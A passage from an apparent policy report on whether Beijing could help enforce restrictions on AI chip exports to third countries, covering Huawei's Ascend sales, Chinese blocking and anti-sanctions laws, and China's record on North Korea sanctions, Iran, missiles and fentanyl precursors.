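Malaysia has twice come close to choosing Huawei's Ascend chips. In May 2025 a deputy minister launched a national AI project and said it would use them to run adapted versions of models such as DeepSeek's. The week before, Washington had warned that using Ascends could breach its export rules, and Beijing threatened legal action against anyone who helped apply the American measures.

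The minister's office soon withdrew the remark about Huawei. Huawei confirmed that it had sold no Ascends in Malaysia and that the government had bought none, according to Lim (2025), in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*. In the meantime, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had shared reports of the speech to justify repealing a rule that limited other countries' access to American chips, including Nvidia's.

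The idea returned in September 2026, with reports that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei for its $494 million national AI project. The government wants more control over national data, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). The state-linked company Telekom Malaysia manages the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. Malaysia was considering the Ascend 910C, an older model than the one in the Egyptian bid, because Huawei was still making few of the 950 series. Stan describes this as potentially the first time a foreign government has openly preferred Chinese accelerators to American ones, though Malaysia had not signed anything at that point.

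If Malaysia spent the whole budget on chips at $20,000 each, it would get about 25,000. In practice it would get fewer, because buildings, networking and electricity would take a large part of the money. Even 25,000 chips would be less than 2% of Huawei's output for 2026. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, but Beijing could still find enough for one government it was keen to win over.

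The US licensing rule of November has given Malaysia a stronger reason to ask for Chinese chips. Tanner's *Nvidia's manufacturing partners halt server shipments to SEA* says Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturing partners such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. If Huawei filled those orders, it would clearly be backfilling.

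### Withholding legacy chips or declining to backfill

To help Washington restrict a third country's AI, Beijing could threaten its supply of legacy chips or simply leave its orders for accelerators unfilled.

| | Withholding legacy chips | Declining to backfill accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| What the country loses | Parts for cars, appliances and power equipment | Computing power |
| Effect on its AI | Small, unless it assembles its own servers | Direct, but limited to what China could have supplied |
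| Who else suffers | Manufacturers in other countries | Hardly anyone |
| Other suppliers | Several, after months of testing | Few, once American companies have refused |
| What China gives up | Sales, and trust in Chinese suppliers | A market it is trying to enter |
| How visible it is | Obvious within weeks | Easy to explain as a shortage |

As with the minerals, withholding legacy chips would not reduce the number of accelerators the restricted country could get, because its smuggled Nvidia servers would arrive with the power chips already installed. China would again be using general economic pressure, and a government that sees AI as essential to its security might accept a few weeks of idle car plants.

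It would also be odd for Washington to request this. Rhodium Group describes American officials weighing tariffs and purchasing bans because they fear dependence on Chinese legacy chips. If China used such dependence against a third country, even at Washington's request, it would confirm that fear.

Declining to backfill has none of these problems, but at present it would deprive a buyer of little computing power. In the earlier example, Huawei had 100,000 chips to spare, and withholding them deprived the buyer of 59,000 H100-equivalents. If Huawei could offer only about 2,000 chips, as in Egypt, the buyer would lose about 1,200. The Malaysian case suggests that the number Huawei could offer depends on how much Beijing wants the sale, and could be well above 2,000 for a favoured customer.

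American policy also affects how many chips Huawei can export. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the US government approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD accelerators to China between December 2025 and May 2026, although the records list them as not yet shipped. If those chips arrived, Chinese companies would need fewer of Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei could export more.

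The November rule on remote access, by contrast, leaves fewer Chinese chips for foreign buyers. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving money from Nvidia to Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026). Washington's restrictions on China are therefore limiting Huawei's exports for now, without any help from Beijing. But the extra orders will also help Huawei pay for the capacity to export later.

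That capacity could grow quickly. Huawei plans a new generation of Ascend chips for 2027 and another for 2028, each with twice the computing power of the one before. If it exported 5% of its chips today, foreign buyers would get about 44,000 H100-equivalents a year. If by 2028 it made twice as many chips and the average chip was four times as powerful, the same 5% would be about 350,000, nearly as much as the Nvidia order in the example. Beijing would find it easier to promise restraint now, before Huawei has foreign customers it would have to cut off, than in two years.

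Even now, China would lose more than chip revenue if it held back exports. The Egyptian order would have been worth perhaps $40 million, a trivial sum for Huawei. But a first completed sale would show other governments that Huawei can deliver, and The Straits Times describes the company as leading a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese AI technology.

The Chinese government also has reason to doubt an American request for restraint. In Egypt, the State Department tried to keep Huawei out of an ordinary government contract so that American companies could get it. If the US government later asked Huawei to turn down a customer on safety grounds, Chinese officials would want to know why this customer was different and whether Nvidia would also turn it down.

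## Does Chinese law allow anyone to help enforce American controls?

On May 13, 2025, the US government warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend chips could be a crime. Eight days later, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) replied that obeying the warning could break Chinese law.

Beijing can punish people under several laws for carrying out foreign restrictions it considers improper. None of these laws stops China from adopting its own restriction, even one identical to an American rule. A Chinese company could therefore safely help enforce an American restriction only after Beijing had ordered the same thing.

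### The exchange over Ascend chips

The American warning relied on General Prohibition 10, which bars people from buying, selling, financing, storing or using goods they know were exported in breach of US controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) applies the rule to advanced Chinese AI chips. The bureau reasons that Chinese companies probably designed these chips with American software, or had them made on machines that depend on American technology. The designer would then have needed a US licence to send its files to the factory, and the factory would have needed another to send back the chips. The bureau presumes that nobody obtained these licences. It names three Ascend models as examples and threatens violators with prison, fines and loss of export privileges. On this reasoning, a Malaysian data centre could break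 US law by using an Ascend chip, even if it had never bought anything American.

MOFCOM called the guidance "typical unilateral bullying" (Wang and Ma, 2025, *China vows to counter US curbs on AI chips*). It warned that anyone who enforced the measures or helped to do so risked breaking the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. But it said only that the measures "may" be discriminatory, which left Beijing free not to act (translation from Geopolitechs, *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War*).

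The guidance targeted Chinese chips, so Huawei lost a possible sale every time a company obeyed it. An American restriction on a third country would mainly hurt the buyer, and different parts of Chinese law would apply.

### The two laws of 2021

Of China's legal measures, its blocking rules apply most directly to American restrictions on business with third countries. MOFCOM's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021) cover foreign measures that unjustifiably stop Chinese companies or citizens from doing normal business with a third country. If Washington told Chinese cloud companies not to serve Pakistan, Beijing could use these rules against the order.

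A Chinese company affected by such a measure must report it to MOFCOM within 30 days. A group of ministries then considers whether the measure violates international law and how it affects China's interests and the rights of Chinese companies. If the group objects, MOFCOM can issue a prohibition order, which bars Chinese companies from complying with the measure unless MOFCOM exempts them. Violators face a warning, an instruction to correct their conduct and possibly a fine. A Chinese company that loses money because someone else complied with the prohibited measure can sue for compensation.

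The duty to report applies even if MOFCOM never issues an order. A cloud company that dropped its Pakistani customers to comply with American controls could therefore be fined for failing to report.

Five months later, the national legislature's standing committee passed the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which ranks above a ministry's rules. Article 12 bars any organisation or individual from carrying out, or helping to carry out, "discriminatory restrictive measures" that a foreign state takes against Chinese citizens or organisations. The article is not limited to people in China, and an injured Chinese party can sue without waiting for a government order. Officials can also place on a countermeasures list anyone who takes part in making or applying such measures, then freeze their assets in China and ban Chinese companies from dealing with them.

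The law doesn't define "help". Geopolitechs asks whether the word would cover a contract clause that requires compliance with the Ascend guidance, or a company's study of the risks of ignoring the guidance. A company that stops buying Ascend chips could also have ordinary business reasons, and a court would have to decide whether those were the real reasons.

Lawyers know of only one lawsuit under Article 12. A Chinese company had built an oil storage and water treatment module for a European customer, which refused to pay after the United States put the builder under sanctions. The builder sued in China, and the case settled for 99.7 million yuan, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). The lawsuit put pressure on the customer, but according to Geopolitechs, the customer still obtained a licence from the US Treasury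 before paying.

### The decrees of 2025 and 2026

China's cabinet, the State Council, has since issued three decrees that give officials more powers. The first, in March 2025, implements the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Under Article 17, officials can summon a company that applies a discriminatory foreign measure, order it to stop, and take further steps that the text doesn't specify. The decree's harsher penalties, such as bans on trade or on leaving the country, apply to people who fail to carry out China's own countermeasures.

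Decree 834, a supply chain regulation published on April 7, 2026, lets officials investigate foreign companies that break off normal transactions with Chinese parties or discriminate against them, and then bar those companies from trade with China. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) notes that Beijing could use this power against a foreign company that refuses to sell to Chinese customers because of its home country's export controls.

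The decree also restricts gathering information about supply chains in China, which could make a joint restriction harder to police. For example, an American chip company would take a risk by asking a Chinese reseller where it had sent its servers.

Decree 835 is the broadest of the three. It took effect on publication, which the Japanese trade-control centre CISTEC, which translated the full text, dates to April 13. The law firm Morgan Lewis also gives April 13 as the effective date, but White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* (2026) gives April 7, the day Premier Li Qiang signed the decree.

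Under this decree, the Ministry of Justice decides whether a foreign state's measure improperly extends that state's jurisdiction beyond its territory. It considers international law, how closely the state is connected to the conduct, and the harm to China. If it announces that a measure is improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so. Chinese citizens and organisations can ask for permission to comply in special circumstances. Foreign companies apparently cannot, although their Chinese subsidiaries can.

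Officials can also order a particular company to stop complying. If it refuses, they can exclude it from government contracts, restrict its trade and data transfers, stop its staff from entering or leaving China, and fine it. Lawyers at Global Law Office, a Chinese firm, argue in CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) that a company faces these penalties only after defying an order addressed to it. But Chinese companies that suffered losses could sue it before then.

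A separate "malicious entity list" covers foreigners who promote improper measures or take part in them. Global Law Office expects it to contain mostly politicians, think tanks, scholars and advisers. An American researcher who campaigned to stop Huawei selling abroad could plausibly be added to it.

| Legal tool | Foreign measures covered | Who must not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking rules (January 2021) | Bans on Chinese trade with third countries | Chinese citizens and organisations, once MOFCOM issues an order |
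| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (June 2021) and its regulations (March 2025) | Discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or organisations | Everyone |
| Decree 834 (April 2026) | Covers conduct: foreign companies' discrimination against Chinese parties or disruption of supply | No general ban on compliance |
| Decree 835 (April 2026) | Any improper use of foreign jurisdiction | Everyone, once the Ministry of Justice announces the measure |

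The blocking rules and the newer Decree 835 both cover foreign restrictions on Chinese trade with third countries. Decree 835 gives the blocking rules priority in these cases, so MOFCOM, rather than the Ministry of Justice, would normally decide how to respond to an American AI restriction of this kind.

### The first orders

MOFCOM issued its first prohibition order under the blocking rules on May 2, 2026, more than five years after adopting them. The order bars companies from recognising, enforcing or complying with American sanctions on five Chinese oil refineries. Washington had frozen the refineries' assets and banned transactions with them over their alleged trade in Iranian oil. The order also binds foreign nationals in China and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations*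 (2026).

This is the closest precedent for AI, because the United States was using sanctions on Chinese companies to restrict a third country. Beijing treated the refineries' dealings with Iran as normal trade and forbade others to help Washington punish them. If the United States alone barred Chinese companies from selling accelerators to Pakistan, MOFCOM could issue almost the same order.

Companies have some room to refuse business for practical reasons. According to one interpretation by lawyers, in CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* (2026), ending a deal that cannot be carried out in practice does not normally breach the order, but refusing a deal that could have gone ahead might. By analogy, Huawei could turn down a foreign buyer because it had no chips to spare, but it would be a mistake to cite American law in the refusal letter.

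On May 15, the Ministry of Justice used Decree 835 for the first time. The ministry declared that a European Union investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, was improper, and forbade anyone to assist it. Beijing objected to how much information European officials had demanded from inside China. The case has little to do with sanctions, but American investigators looking for smuggled chips would want similar records from Chinese banks and traders. Under a joint restriction, the investigators would probably have to request those records through the Chinese government.

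### A control that China has agreed to

All these laws depend on Beijing's judgement that a foreign measure is improper, discriminatory or harmful to China. Beijing would be unlikely to reach that judgement about a restriction it had helped to write. Article 15 of the blocking rules also exempts foreign measures "provided for in treaties or international agreements to which China is a party".

Decree 835 has no such exception, but under Article 4, when China and another state both claim jurisdiction over the same conduct, they can settle the matter by treaty, diplomacy or talks between ministries, according to the text in Xinhua's *Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law has neither the exception nor a provision for such settlements. A Chinese company could still sue under that law, arguing that an agreed restriction discriminated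 against Chinese sellers, though a Chinese court would be unlikely to rule against a policy that Beijing had publicly adopted.

Removing the obstacles would only permit Chinese companies to help. To require it, Beijing could use the Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, and its 2024 regulations on dual-use items. The law covers goods, technology and services that affect national security or China's international obligations, including those on non-proliferation. It also lets the government impose temporary controls on items not yet on its control lists, and ban exports of controlled items to a particular country.

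Under Chinese law, the fine for an unlicensed export worth more than 500,000 yuan is five to ten times the value of the deal. If Huawei sold the refused buyer 100,000 Ascend chips at $20,000 each without a required licence, the sale would be worth $2 billion and the fine would be at least $10 billion.

MOFCOM already uses this legal basis against named buyers. In April 2026, it put seven European organisations, most of them defence companies, on its export control list. This banned exports of dual-use goods to them and banned foreigners from passing them dual-use goods that originated in China. CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026) presents the ban as a response to European sanctions imposed a day earlier, though MOFCOM's stated reason was arms sales to Taiwan. In June, MOFCOM added ten American organisations to the same list. Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding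 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reports that the announcement cited both China's national security and its non-proliferation obligations. An order against a foreign laboratory's AI programme could use almost the same wording.

For a joint restriction on a whole country to bind Chinese companies, Beijing would need to take roughly five steps:

1. Conclude a written agreement with Washington. A private understanding between presidents might not count as an "international agreement" under Article 15, and a company could hardly cite it in court.
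2. Put accelerators under export control, either on the dual-use list or through a temporary control. The October draft catalogue would not be enough, because it leaves out finished chips. Model weights and rented computing power would need their own entries.
3. Name the country, or the organisations in it, that may not receive these items.
4. Forbid foreign buyers to resell them there, as Announcement 61 would do for rare earth magnets.
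5. State that companies may also follow the matching American rule, and withdraw any order that conflicts with it.

A Security Council resolution could replace the first step. China's foreign relations law provides a basis for carrying out the Council's sanctions at home, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026). MOFCOM could take most of the other steps, although some need the cabinet's approval. MOFCOM blocked Nexperia's exports within four days, so drafting the rules would not take long once China's leaders had decided.

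The fifth step would be easier if Washington also wrote its rule for the restricted country separately from its guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips. As long as Washington presumed that these chips were illegal everywhere, it would be asking Beijing to restrict sales to one country while treating Huawei's sales to every other country as violations too.

### Companies with conflicting orders

The table shows the risk companies would face in China if the United States banned AI chip sales to Pakistan and Beijing privately agreed but published nothing.

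| Decision | Chinese party that loses business | Risk under Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia refuses a Pakistani buyer | None | None |
| Huawei declines an order because it is short of chips | Huawei, by its own choice | Very low |
| A Chinese cloud company closes a Pakistani account, citing the American ban | The cloud company | A fine if it fails to report the ban; a prohibition order could follow |
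| An American server maker's Chinese subsidiary cuts off a Chinese reseller that supplies Pakistan | The reseller | A lawsuit, and possibly an investigation of the parent company |
| A Malaysian data centre cancels an Ascend order, citing the American guidance | Huawei | A lawsuit in China, and possibly a place on a countermeasures list |

The server maker is in the worst position, because it may break American law if it keeps supplying the reseller, and the reseller can sue it in China if it stops. Its contract may not protect it either. White & Case warns that once Beijing has declared a foreign rule improper, a foreign company may be unable to use that rule as grounds for ending a contract. A Chinese customer that has promised to obey American export controls may have to choose between breaking the promise and breaking Chinese law.

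A company could argue in an American court that China had forced it to break US law. Geopolitechs doubts that this defense would work where the US government cites national security.

A private instruction from Beijing would be enough for Huawei but not for the server maker. The server maker would have no Chinese order to show a judge, and it could not be sure that MOFCOM would later admit to having given the instruction.

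## Has China enforced supply restrictions on other countries before?

China has helped to restrict supplies to other countries several times, with mixed results. In 2016 and 2017 it voted for UN sanctions that banned most of North Korea's trade, and its ministries ordered Chinese companies to comply. It has also made deals with the United States. It gave up nuclear sales to Iran in 1997 and promised several times not to help other countries build missiles. Under these deals it has also, since November 2025, required licences to export certain chemicals to North America, where traffickers use them to make the synthetic opioid fentanyl.

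China mostly kept its promises about large projects that it controlled itself, such as reactors. Its record is much worse for small parts and bulk goods that private traders can move. An AI restriction would have to cover both kinds of supply, including foreign data centres built by Huawei, which would be hard to keep secret, and small shipments of accelerators, which traders can hide.

### Six resolutions on North Korea

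The UN Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since the country's first nuclear test in 2006. For the first ten years, the sanctions mainly covered weapons and the technology for making them. After more nuclear and missile tests in 2016 and 2017, the Council also banned most of the country's ordinary trade. The table is based on *Written Statement* (Griffiths, 2019), testimony to the US Congress by the coordinator of the UN Panel of Experts, which investigated breaches of the sanctions.

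| Resolution | Adopted | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2270 | March 2, 2016 | Inspection of all cargo to and from North Korea; ban on its coal and iron exports, except sales that support people's livelihoods |
| 2321 | November 30, 2016 | Cap on coal exports; ban on exports of copper, nickel, silver and zinc |
| 2356 | June 2, 2017 | Asset freezes and travel bans for 14 people and four organisations |
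| 2371 | August 5, 2017 | Complete ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 2375 | September 11, 2017 | Caps on oil imports, including 2 million barrels a year of refined products; bans on textile exports, joint ventures and most new work permits abroad |
| 2397 | December 22, 2017 | Cap on refined products cut to 500,000 barrels; ban on imports of machinery, vehicles and metals; workers abroad to return within two years |

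China voted for all six of these resolutions, though it could have vetoed any of them. Most of the new rules were meant to reduce the government's income. In the last resolution, the Council said that money from coal, textiles, seafood and workers' wages helped pay for the weapons. A restriction on AI chips would be more like the older sanctions, which kept particular technologies from the buyer.

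### How Chinese ministries applied them

After each vote, China's foreign ministry sends the text to every ministry and to the provinces' foreign affairs offices, and asks them to carry it out. *Overview of the DPRK Sanctions Regime* (Niu 2024) finds that the foreign ministry usually sends it within two working days. MOFCOM and the customs administration then publish the import and export bans, normally within days or weeks. These bans are administrative orders, which bind Chinese companies but do not need the slower procedure for making law.

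China took much longer to restrict dual-use goods. After Resolution 2270, officials took more than three months to publish the list of items that companies could no longer sell to North Korea, and after Resolution 2371 they took six. Niu gives a range of two to eight months and suggests that the delay occurs because up to five agencies must agree on what belongs on the list.

Accelerators would be dual-use goods, so an AI restriction might be subject to the same delay. MOFCOM blocked Nexperia's exports in four days, but in that case it only had to name a company. A buyer who expected a technical list could stockpile in the months before it took effect. The two governments could avoid this by temporarily banning all accelerators above a simple threshold and working out the details afterwards.

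Beijing seems to have published no orders for the financial sanctions. It told the UN only that the "competent Chinese authorities" were dealing with them. Banks presumably got their instructions privately, and outsiders cannot tell how strict those instructions were.

Niu also finds no public record of China imposing formal sanctions on North Korea without a UN decision, even though this neighbour's nuclear tests alarmed Beijing and it depended on China for fuel. If China never sanctioned North Korea on its own authority, it would probably be even more reluctant to announce a ban on a country that had done it no harm.

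### What happened to coal, oil and money

The 2017 bans affected trade far more than earlier sanctions had. In 2013, China voted for two UN resolutions against North Korea and published a list of about 900 items that its companies could not sell there. Yet *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015), a study for the US Congress, reports that trade between the two countries grew by 10% that year, to $6.5 billion. In 2018, the first full year of the wider bans, China's recorded imports from North Korea collapsed.

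But official statistics leave out smuggling. In 2018 the UN panel found a "massive increase" in illegal transfers of coal and petroleum between ships at sea. Crews worked at night, painted over or swapped ships' names, and switched off or falsified the radio signals that report a ship's identity and position. One government told the panel that North Korea had already exceeded its 500,000-barrel allowance that year, though another government questioned this. The panel concluded that these violations had made the latest sanctions ineffective.

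The growth of transfers at sea suggests that port officials in China and elsewhere were turning away North Korean cargo, since traders would have little reason to use such transfers if they could unload in port. It also suggests that Beijing did less to stop the trade once it moved offshore. Niu mentions satellite photographs of North Korean ships passing coal to Chinese-flagged vessels, and growing allegations that China ignored smuggling near its shores.

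The panel's evidence shows that China's failure to enforce the sanctions was part of a general one. The panel described the financial sanctions as some of the worst-enforced. People working for North Korean banks operated in at least five countries, and North Korea's foreign intelligence agency, the Reconnaissance General Bureau, moved money from closed accounts in the European Union to financial institutions in Asia. Griffiths blames many parties, including insurers and commodity traders that didn't check where ships had been.

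North Korea's purchase of heavy trucks from China is closer to the AI problem. North Korea later used the trucks to carry long-range missiles in a parade. China gave the panel a certificate in which the buyer had promised to use them for hauling timber, but nobody had checked on them after the sale. Without inspections, a certificate stating that 10,000 accelerators were going to a weather service would be no more reliable.

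### The dispute over evidence

China obstructed the panel in some ways but also cooperated with it. According to the panel's reports for 2014 to 2016, China answered 15 of the 19 requests for information it received. The United States answered two of seven, and governments as a whole answered about a third. China also reported its fuel deliveries to North Korea every 30 days and searched port records and ship registers for the investigators.

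The panel ran into trouble when the evidence pointed to China. Its Chinese member was supposed to be independent but asked China's UN mission for instructions while negotiating reports, according to accounts cited by Niu. China held up the panel's final reports in 2010 and 2011. In 2020 a report appeared online but was removed the same day because China had reservations about its findings.

China and Russia also reportedly blocked a notice that would have stopped all refined fuel deliveries for the rest of the year. The cap was in barrels, but fuel deliveries are often measured in tonnes, and members of the sanctions committee disagreed about how to convert tonnes to barrels. A tonne of diesel is about 7.5 barrels and a tonne of petrol about 8.5. So 62,000 tonnes could be 465,000 barrels, which is under the cap, or 527,000, which is over it.

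A cap on AI computing power would lead to the same dispute. The H100-equivalent is also a conversion rate, and it depends on which calculations are measured and how well the software uses the chip. If Huawei's software wastes more of its chips' computing power than Nvidia's does, Beijing could reasonably argue that an Ascend should count for less than its specifications imply. A government that wanted to delay a finding could prolong that argument for months. Counting chips by model would be cruder but harder to dispute.

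In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, and China abstained. By then the sanctions committee had not agreed on a new target since 2018. The sanctions remain in force, but the UN no longer has a team to investigate breaches.

### Why enforcement tightened and loosened

China probably enforced the sanctions strictly in 2017 partly because it feared a war. North Korea tested intercontinental missiles and its largest nuclear device that year, and a war would have reached China's border. After December 2017, North Korea stopped such tests, at least until Griffiths testified in 2019, and its leader began meeting Xi. China then had less reason to enforce the sanctions strictly.

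American pressure also influenced China. In 2011 President Obama told China's leader, Hu Jintao, that the United States would expand its military presence in the region if China did not restrain North Korea. Washington also used its power over banks. After the US Treasury sanctioned North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank in March 2013, the Bank of China closed the North Korean bank's account, even though Beijing opposed UN sanctions on it. An American envoy welcomed the closure as a significant step but noted that the Chinese government had not made the decision.

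The United States would find that second method harder to use today. China now issues blocking orders that let it punish Chinese companies for obeying American sanctions, so a bank in the same position might keep the account open.

China's fear that North Korea would collapse explains why even the strict sanctions had limits. In 2014 US Secretary of State John Kerry said that China supplied all the fuel for North Korea's cars and aircraft. Cutting off that fuel would have put enormous pressure on the government, but could also have toppled it and sent refugees across the border. The UN Security Council capped fuel supplies instead of cutting them off. The same fear may partly explain why China later enforced the sanctions less strictly, because the 2017 bans hurt the whole economy and not only the weapons programme.

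Niu puts more weight on China's worsening relations with the United States. Objections to the panel's work peaked in a report written between February and August 2021, when the two governments were quarrelling publicly. Their rivalry seems to have made Beijing less interested in working with Western countries to keep up pressure on North Korea.

Fear of war and American pressure both rose in 2017, so North Korea's case alone cannot separate their effects. The effect of bad relations is easier to establish because it also appears in drug enforcement. In August 2022 China ended all cooperation with the United States on narcotics and law enforcement, in retaliation for a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. It also deliberately neglected enforcement against its own traffickers until cooperation restarted in November 2023, according to Brookings' *The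 limits of renewed US-China counternarcotics cooperation*. China could suspend a joint restriction on AI just as quickly over a dispute unrelated to AI.

### Supplier groups and the reactors in Pakistan

China joined the Zangger Committee, which lists nuclear goods that need safeguards, in 1997 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. It remains outside the missile, chemical and Wassenaar groups. It applied to join the missile group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, in 2004, but the members, who decide by consensus, have not accepted it.

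China has copied these groups' rules even while outside them. By 2003 it described its control lists as almost the same as those of the nuclear, chemical and missile groups. So it could also copy an American list of accelerators without joining an American-led organisation, and would probably prefer that to joining.

China has also quietly cooperated with efforts it publicly opposes. It refused to join the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led effort to intercept weapons shipments, partly because it feared military searches of ships at sea. But in 2004 US official John Bolton said that China had helped with some interceptions for several years and had worked with the United States to block chemicals bound for North Korea's nuclear programme. This is reasonable evidence that China could quietly tell Huawei to turn down an order while criticising export controls at the UN.

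After joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China could still supply a reactor to Pakistan, a friendly country. Members may sell reactors only to countries that have put all their nuclear facilities under international inspection, a condition known as full-scope safeguards. Pakistan does not meet it because its weapons facilities are closed to inspectors. But the group's rules exempted existing contracts. China had already built one reactor in Pakistan, at Chashma, and it signed a contract for a second on May 5, 2004, just before the group decided on China's membership.

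In 2008 China agreed to build two more reactors at Chashma. Chinese officials argued that these were "based on" a 2003 agreement with Pakistan and that the exemption therefore covered them too. The United States called the plan inconsistent with China's obligations and decided to vote against any special exemption. China went ahead without one. By 2013 it had also reportedly promised Pakistan two reactors in Karachi and a $6.5 billion loan.

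China had a fair defence. The reactors themselves would be under inspection, Pakistan was short of electricity, and in 2008 the United States had supported an exemption for India, which, like Pakistan, keeps its weapons facilities closed to inspectors. American officials did not press the matter very hard. Kan notes that they left it out of their public remarks at a major meeting with China in May 2011.

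An AI agreement would face the same problem with existing contracts. Suppose that before the restriction began, Huawei had agreed to build a Pakistani data centre in stages. China could present every later stage, and every replacement chip, as part of the original deal. To prevent this, the agreement would have to state how many accelerators each existing contract allowed and when deliveries must end.

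### Giving up nuclear sales to Iran

In the mid-1990s the United States asked China to stop nuclear cooperation with Iran. This was a large request because the cooperation was civilian, internationally inspected and allowed by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American officials believed that Iran wanted nuclear weapons and that even inspected projects would help it get them.

In return, Washington would activate a nuclear cooperation agreement the two countries had signed in 1985. Congress had blocked it over China's help to other countries' nuclear programmes. Once active, the agreement would let Chinese companies apply to buy American reactors and technology. The talks took more than two and a half years, and Washington also used threats. In 1996, after a Chinese company sold Pakistan ring magnets for enriching uranium, the United States held up its export bank's loans for China for three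 months.

In October 1997, around the time of a summit in Washington, China agreed to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran and to finish only a few small projects. It gave this assurance in writing, according to the Arms Control Association (1998). In *Einhorn Statement on Nuclear Cooperation with China*, the negotiator Robert Einhorn told Congress that China had already suspended the sale of two power reactors, cancelled a plant for converting uranium, and refused other Iranian requests.

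Some members of Congress wanted to wait a year or so to see whether China kept its promises. Einhorn replied that China was already choosing its reactor suppliers and might buy elsewhere if Washington delayed. He also argued that the agreement would give Washington a way to enforce the promises, since American officials would approve each nuclear export separately and could revoke licences if China cheated.

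The pledge held well at first. But in February 2001 the CIA stopped telling Congress that it appeared to be holding, and in 2003 the agency's director warned that Chinese firms might be "backing away" from it. Over the following years, Chinese companies reportedly sold Iran special metals, valves and gauges that are useful for enriching uranium. These complaints were mostly about goods from individual companies, and the two reactors that Beijing had suspended were never built.

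The Iran pledge is much easier to explain if China's talk of equal access to technology is a bargaining position than if it is a principle. Iran was a treaty member buying inspected civilian technology, the sort of buyer that China's UN resolution on peaceful uses is meant to protect. Beijing gave up the sales because Washington offered it something more valuable. But that was a generation ago, and China needs American technology less now.

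### Selling the same missile promise three times

The missile deals were less successful. The United States sanctioned China in 1991 and 1993 for missile transfers to Pakistan. According to Scoblic (2000), in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*, the United States lifted the sanctions each time after little more than a year, when China promised to follow the missile regime's guidelines. The guidelines mainly restrict missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, roughly what an early nuclear warhead would require.

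China delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan in November 1992, nine months after it had confirmed the first promise. Two months before the delivery, the United States had approved a sale of 150 fighter aircraft to Taiwan, though Kan thinks China had probably already planned the transfer. The second promise, in October 1994, worked better for complete missiles, but Chinese companies kept supplying components and know-how, which helped Pakistan build its own missiles.

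The United States therefore asked for a broader promise. On November 21, 2000, China's foreign ministry said that China would not help any country "in any way" to develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and that it would publish a list of controlled parts and technology. Within an hour, the United States responded by waiving its sanctions on Chinese suppliers for past sales to Pakistan and Iran. It also resumed processing licences for American satellites to launch on Chinese rockets, but it imposed sanctions on the Pakistani and Iranian buyers.

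When reporters asked whether the deal was watertight, State Department spokesman Richard Boucher said there would be no leakage "if the rules are applied", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000). The rules did not exist yet, but China had promised to publish them "at an early date". It did so 21 months later, shortly before another summit.

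In the meantime, a Chinese company reportedly sent 12 shipments of missile parts to Pakistan. In September 2001 Washington put new sanctions on a Chinese company, which stopped the satellite licences again. The Arms Control Association (2001) reported that at talks that October, China would not give "authoritative assurances" that it was carrying out the agreement. China also seems to have treated contracts signed before the November 2000 deal as exempt, since President Bush's national security adviser told it to stop in 2002.

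The deal did leave China with missile export rules, issued in 2002, that gave its officials a legal basis for refusing sales, which they had previously lacked. But they did not always use it. The United States imposed sanctions on the trader Li Fangwei or his companies 14 times between 2004 and 2014 over missile-related sales to Iran. China didn't arrest him, although foreign reporters had been able to contact him.

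The United States gained less each time because China's promises overlapped. In exchange, it mainly removed penalties it had imposed or threatened, which it could restore if China broke its word. The shift from complete missiles to components shows why the wording of an AI ban would matter. If China stopped exporting only finished accelerators, Chinese companies could still help the buyer with chip designs, networking equipment or engineers.

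### Chemicals for fentanyl

In 2019, at Washington's request, China imposed controls on the whole family of fentanyl drugs, and direct shipments almost stopped. China had been the source of 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that American officials seized from shipments to the United States in 2016 and 2017. After the 2019 controls, Mexican cartels made the drug themselves from Chinese precursors, the chemicals used to produce it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026).

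In February 2025 President Trump imposed a 10% tariff on Chinese goods over the precursors, and he doubled it in March. After he met Xi in South Korea that autumn, he cut it to 10% from November 10. In return, China would stop shipping certain chemicals to North America and strictly control others "to all destinations in the world", according to the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14357* (2025). The cut saved importers $10 billion on every $100 billion of goods.

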